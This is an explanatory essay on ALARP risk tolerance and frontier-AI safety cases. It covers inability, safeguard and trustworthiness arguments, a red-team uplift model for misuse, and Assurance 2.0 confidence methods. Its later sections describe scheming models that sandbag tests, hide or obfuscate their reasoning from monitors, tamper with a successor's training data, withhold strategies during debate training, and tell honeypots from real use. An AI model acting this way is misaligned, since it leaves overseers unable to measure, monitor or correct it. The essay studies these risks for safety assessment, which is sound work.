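ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", concerns what a duty holder could still do to reduce a risk. The standard definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that this differs from balancing costs against benefits, because the duty holder must take the measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if its costs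 exceed its benefits.

HSE regards an annual risk of death as unacceptable for all but exceptional groups if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society". It regards a risk below 1 in a million for either as broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is ALARP. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), about 1 worker in 13,000 died at work in 1999/2000.

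Suppose, with invented figures, that a pool has 2,000 regular swimmers and expects one drowning every 100 years. The average risk is then 1 in 200,000 per swimmer per year, so the operator has to consider further measures. Underwater cameras that raise an alarm when somebody stops moving should prevent half the drownings. Once the cameras are in, an additional lifeguard should prevent half of those that remain.

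To compare lives with money, the operator needs a value for preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. The figure comes from accidents at work, so it is only an approximation for swimmers. The operator also needs a disproportion factor, which is the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before the difference counts as gross. HSE has no formula for this factor, but its rules of thumb are up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. This pool's risk is towards the lower end of the tolerable range, so 2 is a reasonable choice.

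| | Underwater cameras | Additional lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Value of preventing them | £11,320 | £5,660 |
| Cost per year | £15,000 | £60,000 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 1.3 | 10.6 |
| Result with a factor of 2 | Required | Not required |

The cameras cost more than they are worth, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them, but ALARP requires the operator to install them. It does not require a lifeguard, even with a disproportion factor of 10.

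HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* adds several conditions. The operator must count every benefit, including the prevention of non-fatal injuries, which the table omits. Some estimates may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so narrowly failing the test is not a convincing reason to reject a measure. The lifeguard's ratio is more than five times the permitted one, so a threefold error would not change the result. The calculation also cannot override recognised good practice. If good practice for pools of this size included the additional lifeguard, the operator would have to employ one or show that something else worked at least as well.

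HSE decides most cases by good practice, without calculation. For a new technology with no established practice, it tells duty holders to follow whatever existing practice applies, then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. It also warns its staff that a standard adopted by a few employers does not become ALARP until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. No body has that role and record for frontier AI, so a developer that rejects a competitor's safeguard as excessive can rely only on its own argument.

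### When the arithmetic breaks down

The pool calculation works because drownings are common enough to count and each kills one person. Suppose a safeguard for a language model costs £5 million a year and reduces the chance of an attack that would kill 2,000 people. Preventing that attack is worth about £4.5 billion. If the safeguard lowers the annual probability by 1 in 100, the benefit is £45 million and the developer must adopt it. If it lowers the probability by 1 in a million, the benefit is about £4,500 and no usual disproportion factor would require it. With a factor of 10, the developer must adopt the safeguard if it lowers the probability by more than about 1 in 9,000.

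Nobody can say which side of that line a real safeguard falls on. Koessler and colleagues describe risk estimates for frontier AI as highly unreliable, because they depend on expert judgement and on models of events that have never happened. Costs are much easier to establish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

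Unbounded severity makes the problem worse. Feakins and colleagues write that if there were even a negligible chance that a model would cause an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Any reduction in the risk would then be infinitely valuable, so the developer would have to adopt every safeguard, however slight its effect, and the most effective one would be not to release the model. The calculation also could not rank a safeguard that halved the risk above one that reduced it by a billionth.

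Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, because a duty holder may release a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so ALARP helps only after somebody has put a finite figure on the catastrophe or set the calculation aside. Regulators also disagree widely about acceptable risk when the harm is finite. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years.

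Part of the ALARP test can be applied without numbers. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, reduced the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An AI developer can answer both in words, by listing the further safeguards it considered and explaining why it rejected each one, and a regulator can dispute those reasons without knowing the probability of a pandemic.

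### Integrity levels and capability thresholds

Since they cannot measure risk well, AI developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs additional safeguards. These serve as acceptance criteria, because the developer may go ahead if the model is below the threshold or has adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving the thresholds from a limit on risk. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is too much, then trace the paths from capabilities to harm, and set the threshold at the ability where the risk would exceed the limit. They recommend that risk limits only inform these decisions, not determine them, until risk estimates improve. Some rules also rely on the amount of computing power used in training, but this is a cruder measure, suitable only for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

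Feakins and colleagues compare capability thresholds with the safety integrity levels (SILs) used in engineering. An engineer assesses the risk, determines which SIL is needed, and works out how much the safety measures must reduce the risk and by what means. The resemblance is only partial, because a capability threshold describes a danger rather than a target for protection. The closer counterpart to a SIL is the standard that safeguards must meet once a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI requires that safeguards for a model at the High threshold "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no overall figure for what is sufficient. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. A threshold set in this way may be too strict where few people could use the capability to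 do harm, and it gives no assurance that the remaining risk is acceptable.

SILs and AI developers' thresholds also differ in who sets them. SILs usually rest on industry standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, while AI developers write their own thresholds under voluntary commitments. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards suffice, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, and that September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The new rules may well be stricter, but OpenAI can change the rules its own models must meet, which a car manufacturer cannot do on its own with ISO 26262.

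Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, although regulators would need the expertise to check companies' estimates and perhaps to produce their own. HSE based its limit for major industrial sites on a judgement by ministers about the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to local people, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. Under HSE's criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The ministers had a risk estimate to consider, whereas a government deciding about a frontier model would at present have to rely mainly on what the model can do.

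## Arguments that a language model will not cause severe harm

If a language model cannot do anything very dangerous, its developer only has to show that it cannot. Once the model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to explain why nobody will misuse it and, for a very capable model, why the model will not cause severe harm by itself. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the possible arguments with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, is in jail, or does not steal, or because the head of the security company vouches that it is safe.

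The infant stands for an inability argument and the honest robber for a trustworthiness argument. The jail stands for a control argument, which covers safeguards that stop people from misusing a model and containment of a model that itself tries to cause harm. The head of the security company stands for an AI adviser whose judgement people accept because the systems have become too complex for them to assess. The developer must first show that the adviser is trustworthy, so an argument that relies on the adviser has all the weaknesses of a trustworthiness argument.

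Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expect developers to move through these types in order as models become more powerful. They rate tests for dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but think the resulting argument will not last, because the more useful a model becomes, the harder it is to argue that it is incapable of harm. For example, a system that could do half of the mental work in a large economy, by value, could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet.

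### Inability: from a threat to a test score

The template by Goemans and colleagues lays out an inability argument about hacking. The developer begins with a threat model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice.

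The template calls for tests of at least the hacking threats that need the least sophisticated abilities, on the assumption that a model too weak for these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumption is unsafe because language models have uneven abilities, and a model that is no use to a beginner might still save an expert a week on one hard step. The developer may also overlook a threat because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

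Testers cannot attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, safe exercises that should predict performance in a real attack. In this case the tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. A computer can mark them by checking whether the solver found the string. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how people at each skill level perform without the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that non-experts with a search engine solve 20 puzzles out of 100 and apprentices solve 45. If non-experts who use the model solve 30, the claim still holds because they remain below the apprentices, even though the model has helped them solve 50% more puzzles. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template needs a finer measure of the help a model gives, one that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

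This step assumes that the puzzles resemble real attacks and that volunteers in a study try as hard as criminals would. The developer may also be tempted to choose puzzles that its model fails, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice.

The developer can test how well people solve the hacking puzzles with the model's help, or how well the model solves them as an agent with access to tools. Both tests matter because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that is better at hacking than they are. A low score counts as evidence only if the testers brought out everything the model can do. They should try many prompts, add a web browser and other software, and train the model further on similar tasks until more effort brings little improvement.

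Even then, the score may be too low. A state with a private collection of vulnerabilities could train the same model on better examples than the testers had. Goemans and colleagues would allow for this by setting a conservative pass mark. The model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that current models could do this. They also regarded further training as some protection, because a model trained on good solutions should find it hard to keep failing on purpose.

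The developer then argues from the score that the model is poor at the puzzles, and therefore that it cannot give the non-expert an apprentice's abilities. The developer combines this with similar results for the other threats to conclude that the model poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack. Each inference has a side-claim, and the template supports some of these with expert opinion and assumes others, for example that careless testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for an unduly low score.

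A margin of safety can make up for some of this uncertainty. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of each dangerous task to see how far the model is from being able to do the task itself. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could do so little that clever prompts or better software around it are not a concern. A model that solves every version but the hardest has almost no margin, and a new technique could enable it to do the dangerous task after release.

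### Where the inability argument has run out

Before it was renamed in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. In late 2024, Goemans and colleagues observed that developers relied largely on such inability arguments, whether or not they wrote them down.

Within months, the argument became harder to make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) quotes statements from early 2025 in which OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need the safeguards of its third safety level. By May, Anthropic had put those safeguards in place for a new release. OpenAI's Astra has now met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity,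 a level above High, so the main claim of the hacking template would be false for that model.

An inability argument can fail before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues point out that a developer can prove a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. A model that solves the proxy tasks may still be unable to carry out the real attack, but the developer no longer has evidence of that. The developer must then either devise harder tests or treat the model as capable.

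The argument that a model is incapable of causing severe harm can fail in one domain and hold in another. A model that can hack may still be unable to help someone make a pathogen. Its safety case may therefore need to include safeguards against hacking while relying on the model's inability to help make pathogens.

### Safeguards: from red-team effort to expected harm

Clymer wrote the 2025 example case with different coauthors than the 2024 framework. It concerns a hypothetical developer whose tests have shown that its AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the added harm, measured for instance in expected deaths per year, below a threshold.

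The case focuses on novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, and separate models called classifiers block harmful questions and answers. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to open new accounts. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) and updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to block the ones it learns of.

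To measure how well the safeguards work, experts compile a set of harmful requests that covers the route to the harm. The developer then pays a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and get the requests answered. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards, and plots a curve for each red team member showing the number of requests answered against the time spent.

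The developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their record, because actually banning their accounts would interrupt the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks. The developer pays contractors a bonus for success and gives them no shares in the company, since shareholders would have a reason to find nothing.

Clymer and colleagues feed the resulting curve into what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk. It has these inputs:

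- a, the number of attempts that novices make per year.
- D, the average damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that novices are willing to spend.
- n(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the assistant.
- p(t), the same chance with an unprotected assistant.
- Q, the number of requests a novice would send an unprotected assistant per day.
- E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

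Only E(r) comes from the red team. Experts estimate the rest, using tests of the assistant's capabilities for p(t) and Q. The safeguards work by costing time. With an unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, a novice needs E(r) days more to reach the same chance of success, so the protected curve s(t) satisfies:

s(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q)

The added risk per year, U, is then:

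U = a × D × ∫ [s(t) − n(t)] f(t) dt

This formula has n(t) in the risk without the assistant, where the published version has p(t), seemingly by mistake.

Suppose, hypothetically, that novices make 100 attempts a year, each successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average, and the accepted limit is 10 additional expected deaths a year. The red team spends three days evading safeguards to get one day's worth of requests answered, so only a quarter of a novice's time would be useful. Twelve months with the protected assistant are therefore equivalent to three months with the unprotected one.

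| Time spent on the attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the assistant | Chance with unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 4 months | 15 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 12 months | 5 | 0.02% | 1% | 0.12% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 1 | 88 | 7.5 |

In the last column, a novice who gives up after a month has done only about a week of useful work. Any success in the model takes at least two weeks, so the chance of success is zero. The assistant with safeguards adds 6.5 expected deaths a year and passes, but without them it would add 87. Five persistent novices account for 6 of the 7.5 expected deaths, because the safeguards mainly stop impatient people.

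The result also depends on the estimate of how many people try. If the experts had estimated 200 attempts a year, the assistant would add 13 deaths with the same safeguards, and it would fail. Red-teaming could not reveal an error in this estimate, because it measures only how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, including that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They think each can be made conservative, meaning that it errs towards overstating the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis and Papadatos, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, which break an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed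 and how much damage they do. If a famous assistant tempted more people to try, these models could account for the increase, whereas the uplift model would need a new value for a.

The formula can also produce a negative result. If evading the safeguards took so long that novices did better without the assistant, s(t) would fall below n(t), and the safeguards would get credit for preventing harm that had nothing to do with the assistant. Sensible novices would stop using the assistant, so the developer should use the higher of s(t) and n(t).

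Safeguards can also fail after release, because far more people then look for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within one month, restricting access if necessary. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden spread of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request answered. In the simulation, novices partway through an attempt then progress as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a correction within one month would be fast enough.

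The evidence for this promise is the developer's own written policy, so, as in the hacking template, it remains doubtful whether the company would withdraw its model. Feakins and colleagues suggest that safety may depend more on the organisation running a system as the system becomes more capable. They object to earlier work that implied organisational arguments mattered only for weaker systems. Records of practice drills, or of times the developer did restrict access, would be stronger evidence for the promise.

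The case also contains an inability argument. The developer has to claim that the assistant could help only novices cause harm above the threshold, and only by one route. The evidence for this claim is an expert assessment of capability tests. If the assistant also gives substantial help to a well-funded group, the conclusion could be wrong even when the calculation for novices is correct.

Hacking fits this argument badly. Clymer and colleagues warn that the argument is hard to make when there are many routes to harm or when a few requests are enough to cause it, and they leave harms that happen within days as an open problem. An attacker with a working jailbreak might need only one new vulnerability. Having a month to respond would then be useless, and the developer would have to stop the first few successful attempts, so the example is a poor guide for a model like Astra. Clymer and colleagues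 also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

### Trustworthiness: when the model could hide its aims

According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), arguments that depend on a model's capabilities staying below some level will eventually fail, and developers will have to argue that the model reliably behaves as intended. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues say this is hard to show because conditions after release may differ from those in the tests, and some inputs that trigger catastrophic behaviour may be so rare that no tester tries them.

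The hardest case is a model that behaves well because it is being watched. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, use "scheming" for an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, conceals this and plans strategically. Such a system might do poorly in a test on purpose to look harmless, or tamper with the training data of its successor. They split the risk into three factors:

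P(unacceptable outcome through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

If a developer put each factor at 10%, the risk would be 1 in 1,000. Balesni and colleagues think any such figures would very likely be miscalibrated and use the formula only to organise the reasoning. A developer would use capability tests to estimate both whether a model can scheme and how much harm it could do if it did. If the model deliberately underperformed on these tests, both factors would look small, so a single mistake could make the estimated risk far too low.

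The developer can try to keep each factor small. To show that the model cannot scheme, the developer tests whether it can recognise that people with other goals have power over it, and then play along, evade them or change their minds. Balesni and colleagues distinguish three forms of this reasoning. Visible reasoning is plain to anyone who reads the model's output. Obfuscated reasoning is disguised in the output, for example in words with a private meaning. Hidden reasoning happens inside the model or in notes that nobody monitors.

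A developer can argue that monitoring would catch a model capable only of the visible form. Balesni and colleagues thought the methods of 2024 could not show that monitoring would work for a model capable of the hidden form. That leaves interpretability, which tries to determine what a model is doing by examining its internal workings. Apollo Research, where many of them worked, has written that no existing technique has proved robust enough to support a safety case.

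Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, threatens every one of these tests, and further training only partly solves the problem. For example, if a model could solve hard physics problems by writing a simulation but the developer trains it only on mathematical derivations, the training may steer it away from its best method and lead the developer to underestimate its ability. The training examples also have to come from someone at least as capable as the model would be if it tried.

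To show that the model will not scheme even though it can, the developer can give it fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and check that it does not take them. The developer can also argue that its training process lacks the features that have produced signs of scheming in other models. Balesni and colleagues treat both only as supporting arguments, because they think the science is too immature for either to be the core of a safety case. Most of their paper therefore concerns the model's inability to deceive as well as its inability to do harm.

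### Training for honesty through debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) base their argument mainly on training. They imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent, somewhat better than human researchers, for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take a person a week or two, and produces something like a research paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results that nobody can check.

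In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The version in the sketch is called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a conclusion into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability. Checking every possible argument and counterargument would take too much computation, so the debate follows only one path through them. Strong debaters should choose the path that matters, just as one game between strong Go players gives evidence of who is better without covering every possible game. If honest answers win more often than dishonest ones, training should make the system honest. Buhl and colleagues use "honest" here to mean that the system's answers are correct.

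Their safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The rate of mistakes stays below a slightly higher limit during use, because training continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about best play can fail through exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it "prefers" people not to know about. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for ruling this out but no robust method, and they call the lack of one a major gap. They suspect that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, but they describe this as mostly a hunch and list no evidence for it.

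Obfuscated arguments are a problem for the claim about correct answers, because a dishonest debater may present an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in a practical amount of time. Buhl and colleagues believe the new form of debate makes this a losing strategy. The method works only if the outcome is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the final answer, and the evidence for stability is also missing. Without stability, the method returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* also treats stability as a condition for avoiding obfuscated arguments, and lists preventing exploration hacking among the things still needed.

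Judges may err too. Random errors should cancel out over a long training run, but the system would learn to exploit a consistent bias. Researchers can check judges' decisions against known answers in mathematics, but success there may not carry over to the questions debate is meant for, whose answers nobody can check.

Continued training keeps the error rate down only if the stakes are low. If no single decision can do more than £1,000 of damage and retraining takes place after every 100 decisions, the worst loss before a correction is £100,000. In theory, with a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an ideal system grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision falls. But a low average does not rule out severe harm if one decision could cause a catastrophe.

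A low error rate is not enough to show that a few mistakes are tolerable, because a scheming system might choose which mistakes to make. With 100,000 actions in a session and an error rate of 0.1%, 100 actions could be wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about each error and require the developer to show that no 100 actions taken inside the data centre could together cause an unacceptable outcome. This is why they keep the data centre offline and reset it after every session.

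At the time these two papers appeared, nobody could verify the following assumptions:

- The developer has thought of every capability through which the model could cause severe harm.
- The tests bring out the full extent of those capabilities, even if the model underperforms on purpose.
- The model cannot reason about deception in a form that monitoring would miss.
- Good behaviour in honeypots reflects how the model behaves in real use, and not that it can tell a test from the real thing.
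- The model has not withheld strategies during debate training.
- Debate outcomes are stable, so that small errors do not change the answer.
- Human judges have no systematic bias on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Buhl and colleagues say that a strong argument of this kind isn't yet possible. They suggest combining it with independent arguments, such as those based on honeypots or evidence from a model's internal workings, so that a safety case could still hold if one of them is flawed. This helps only if the arguments fail for different reasons, and deliberate concealment by the model could make several fail at once.

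### Sketches, templates and one developer's case

Most of the published work shows what a case might look like and was never the basis of a decision. Buhl and colleagues (2024) do not claim that their outline for a current model would be sufficient or sound. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024), which concerns sabotage by a model, says that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. The exception is a published case in which Google DeepMind argues that its models are unable to scheme.

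| Author | Main argument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024 | All four types | Framework |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | Inability, several catastrophic risks | Sketch |
| Goemans and colleagues, 2024 | Inability, hacking | Template |
| Balesni and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly inability, scheming | Sketch |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Several, sabotage | Sketches |
| Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025 | Safeguards, misuse by novices | Example for an invented developer |
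| Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025 | Trustworthiness, sabotage of research | Sketch |
| *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, 2025 | Inability to trustworthiness, manipulation | Framework |
| Feakins and colleagues, 2026 | Risk reduction from design onwards, weapons and deception | Case study |
| Google DeepMind | Inability, scheming | A developer's own case |

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports an external review of the DeepMind case using a method called Assurance 2.0. The reviewers found substantial new concerns that affected how much the case covers and how far decision-makers can rely on it. They also warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken the argument when developers write their own cases. The sketches have not been tested this way, since their writers could leave a box blank wherever evidence was missing.

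## How far the argument can be trusted

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case used Assurance 2.0, a method for finding out how much doubt an argument leaves. Robin Bloomfield, of the consultancy Adelard, and the computer scientist John Rushby developed it for systems such as aircraft and reactors. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they compare a doubt about an argument to a hazard in a machine, because people have to look for both. The triage assistant example, which uses invented figures, shows where such doubts start.

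### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose that 300 of the assistant's 5,000 test consultations concern seriously ill patients, and that it sends every one of them to a doctor. Its true miss rate may still be above the observed rate of zero. An assistant that misses 1 serious case in 200 would catch all 300 about 22% of the time.

Statisticians deal with this by using the rule of three. If a test of n cases produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

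(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The developer can truthfully report a perfect score on 300 serious cases, but the health service still cannot rule out a miss rate of 1%, which would mean 500 missed cases a year among 50,000 seriously ill patients. Lowering that upper bound to 50 would take 3,000 serious cases without a miss. A single miss among the 300 would raise it to nearly 800.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the same limit in another way. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. For the triage assistant, the next 300 seriously ill patients will arrive in little more than two days.

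Testing alone could never justify the safety of an airliner, because showing that a catastrophic failure happens at most once in a billion flight-hours would take about 115,000 years. Engineers need much less testing because they already know a lot about the design. If they are 95% confident before testing that the software has no critical faults, then after n hours without a failure they can expect about 10n more. The developer of a language model has much weaker grounds for such prior confidence, since nobody can trace in detail how the model produces its answers. The safety argument for a language model therefore has to rely more on test results than an aircraft's does.

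### A doubt and what becomes of it

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real consultations. The 300 test cases are not, because their writers all used fluent English. The context of the triage case covers anyone who types in English, including a man who moved to the country last year and writes that his chest is "heavy like stone". This mismatch is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case.

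If one in ten seriously ill patients has limited English, the tests provide no evidence about 5,000 people a year. An assistant that missed one in ten of these patients would miss 500 a year, as well as up to 450 who write fluently.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish defeaters that undercut a claim from those that rebut it. The fluent English is an undercutting defeater, because the test results may be correct and still not support a claim about all patients. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the record of a real patient with meningitis whom the assistant told to rest. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, add defeaters that undermine the evidence itself, such as the discovery that some of the 300 diagnoses were wrong.

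In Assurance 2.0, anyone with a doubt, even a vague one, attaches it to the part of the diagram it concerns. The claim it affects then counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, including the top one. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), the case stays open until somebody has investigated the doubt and recorded the result as a small argument of its own.

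The triage team might collect 300 messages from seriously ill patients with limited English and find that the assistant misses none. That refutes the defeater as it stands, although by the rule of three the assistant could still miss up to 50 of the 5,000 patients. The refuted defeater remains in the file so that later readers with the same worry can see how it was answered and challenge the refutation, for instance if an interpreter tidied up the messages first.

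If the assistant misses nine of the 300, the defeater is sustained. The developer must then narrow the claim or change the assistant, perhaps by having it pass unclear messages to a nurse. A developer can also accept a small flaw as a residual doubt, but must explain in writing why its likelihood and impact are tolerable.

A sustained defeater of this kind leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. The assistant may well give most of these patients good advice. But the safety case has to show that it does, so the release can be stopped without proof that the assistant is dangerous.

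Assurance 2.0 also calls for separating what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American aircraft in the Second World War. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The engine needed the armour, even though these figures seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the count covered only planes that had survived, and those hit in the engine had mostly not come back.

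The triage tests have a similar flaw. The developer wrote them from the records of patients whose diagnosis is known, so they leave out every illness that no doctor identified. Those are probably among the hardest to recognise from a few typed sentences.

The method makes a doubt harder to ignore, but only once somebody has thought of it. Gohar and Hunter (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that the search for such doubts, or defeaters, has no agreed structure, and they sort defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories as a starting point. Barrett and colleagues supply a checklist for safety cases about hacking, which includes fallacies such as using "uplift" in a stricter sense at the top of the argument than lower down.

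### How doubt adds up

The claim that the triage assistant does not wrongly reassure seriously ill patients rests on three sub-claims and on the side-claim that these cover every route to false reassurance. Suppose a careful reader is 95% confident in each of the four. The reader's confidence in the whole branch is then:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

With 20 such claims, the probability that all of them are true is 0.36. Each step would look convincing, but the argument would more likely than not contain a false claim.

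This figure measures confidence in an argument and is easily confused with the risk to patients. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the accuracy of a weather forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 when predicting sunshine. A developer can also raise confidence by making a weaker claim. The 300 results without a miss support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, or below 2% with 99.8% confidence.

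The multiplication is valid only if the claims are independent, or if each percentage already assumes that the other claims are true. In the triage case, the same doctors might have written the test consultations and reviewed the trial transcripts. If they share a blind spot about appendicitis, both sub-claims fail together. If all four claims were either all true or all false, confidence in the branch would be 95%.

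A reader who doesn't know how the claims are related can only say that confidence lies between 80% and 95%. The lower figure comes from the "sum of doubts", which subtracts the four 5% doubts from 100%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this method too, but the lower bound holds however the claims are related, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

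When every claim in an argument has to be true, multiplying the claims' probabilities usually gives a figure that is too pessimistic if the claims share a cause of failure. When either of two arguments would be enough, multiplying their chances of failure gives a figure that is too optimistic, which is more dangerous. Suppose the capability tests and the monitoring of a model each have a 10% chance of failing. Multiplying gives a 1% chance that both fail. But a model able to hide its abilities from the testers might also be able to evade the monitor, and then the true figure could be close to 10%.

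Multiplication also gives a higher result when a case has fewer sub-claims. If the triage team deletes the sub-claim that patients understand the advice, the result rises from 81% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and answer that the deletion leaves a gap in the logic, which the author must repair before calculating anything. They used the numbers only to compare arguments and to decide where more work was needed. In August 2025 they added a note that they no longer recommend multiplication or the sum of doubts for general use. They now prefer a method that takes account of why the sub-claims support the claim above them.

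More elaborate mathematics has not solved the problem either. In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway studied 12 published methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one claim depends on others. Five used theories of evidence that distinguish disbelief from ignorance, and two used other approaches. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples that the methods' inventors had used to illustrate them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, every method could then produce implausible results.

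Graydon and Holloway also found that the inventors seldom tested their methods by experiment or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into use. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods fail because they use probability to detect gaps in the logic as well as to measure confidence. In their own approach, they therefore calculate confidence only after a human reader has judged the argument sound. This order seems sensible, though it leaves the most important judgement, whether the argument is sound, unquantified.

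### Putting probabilities on a frontier case

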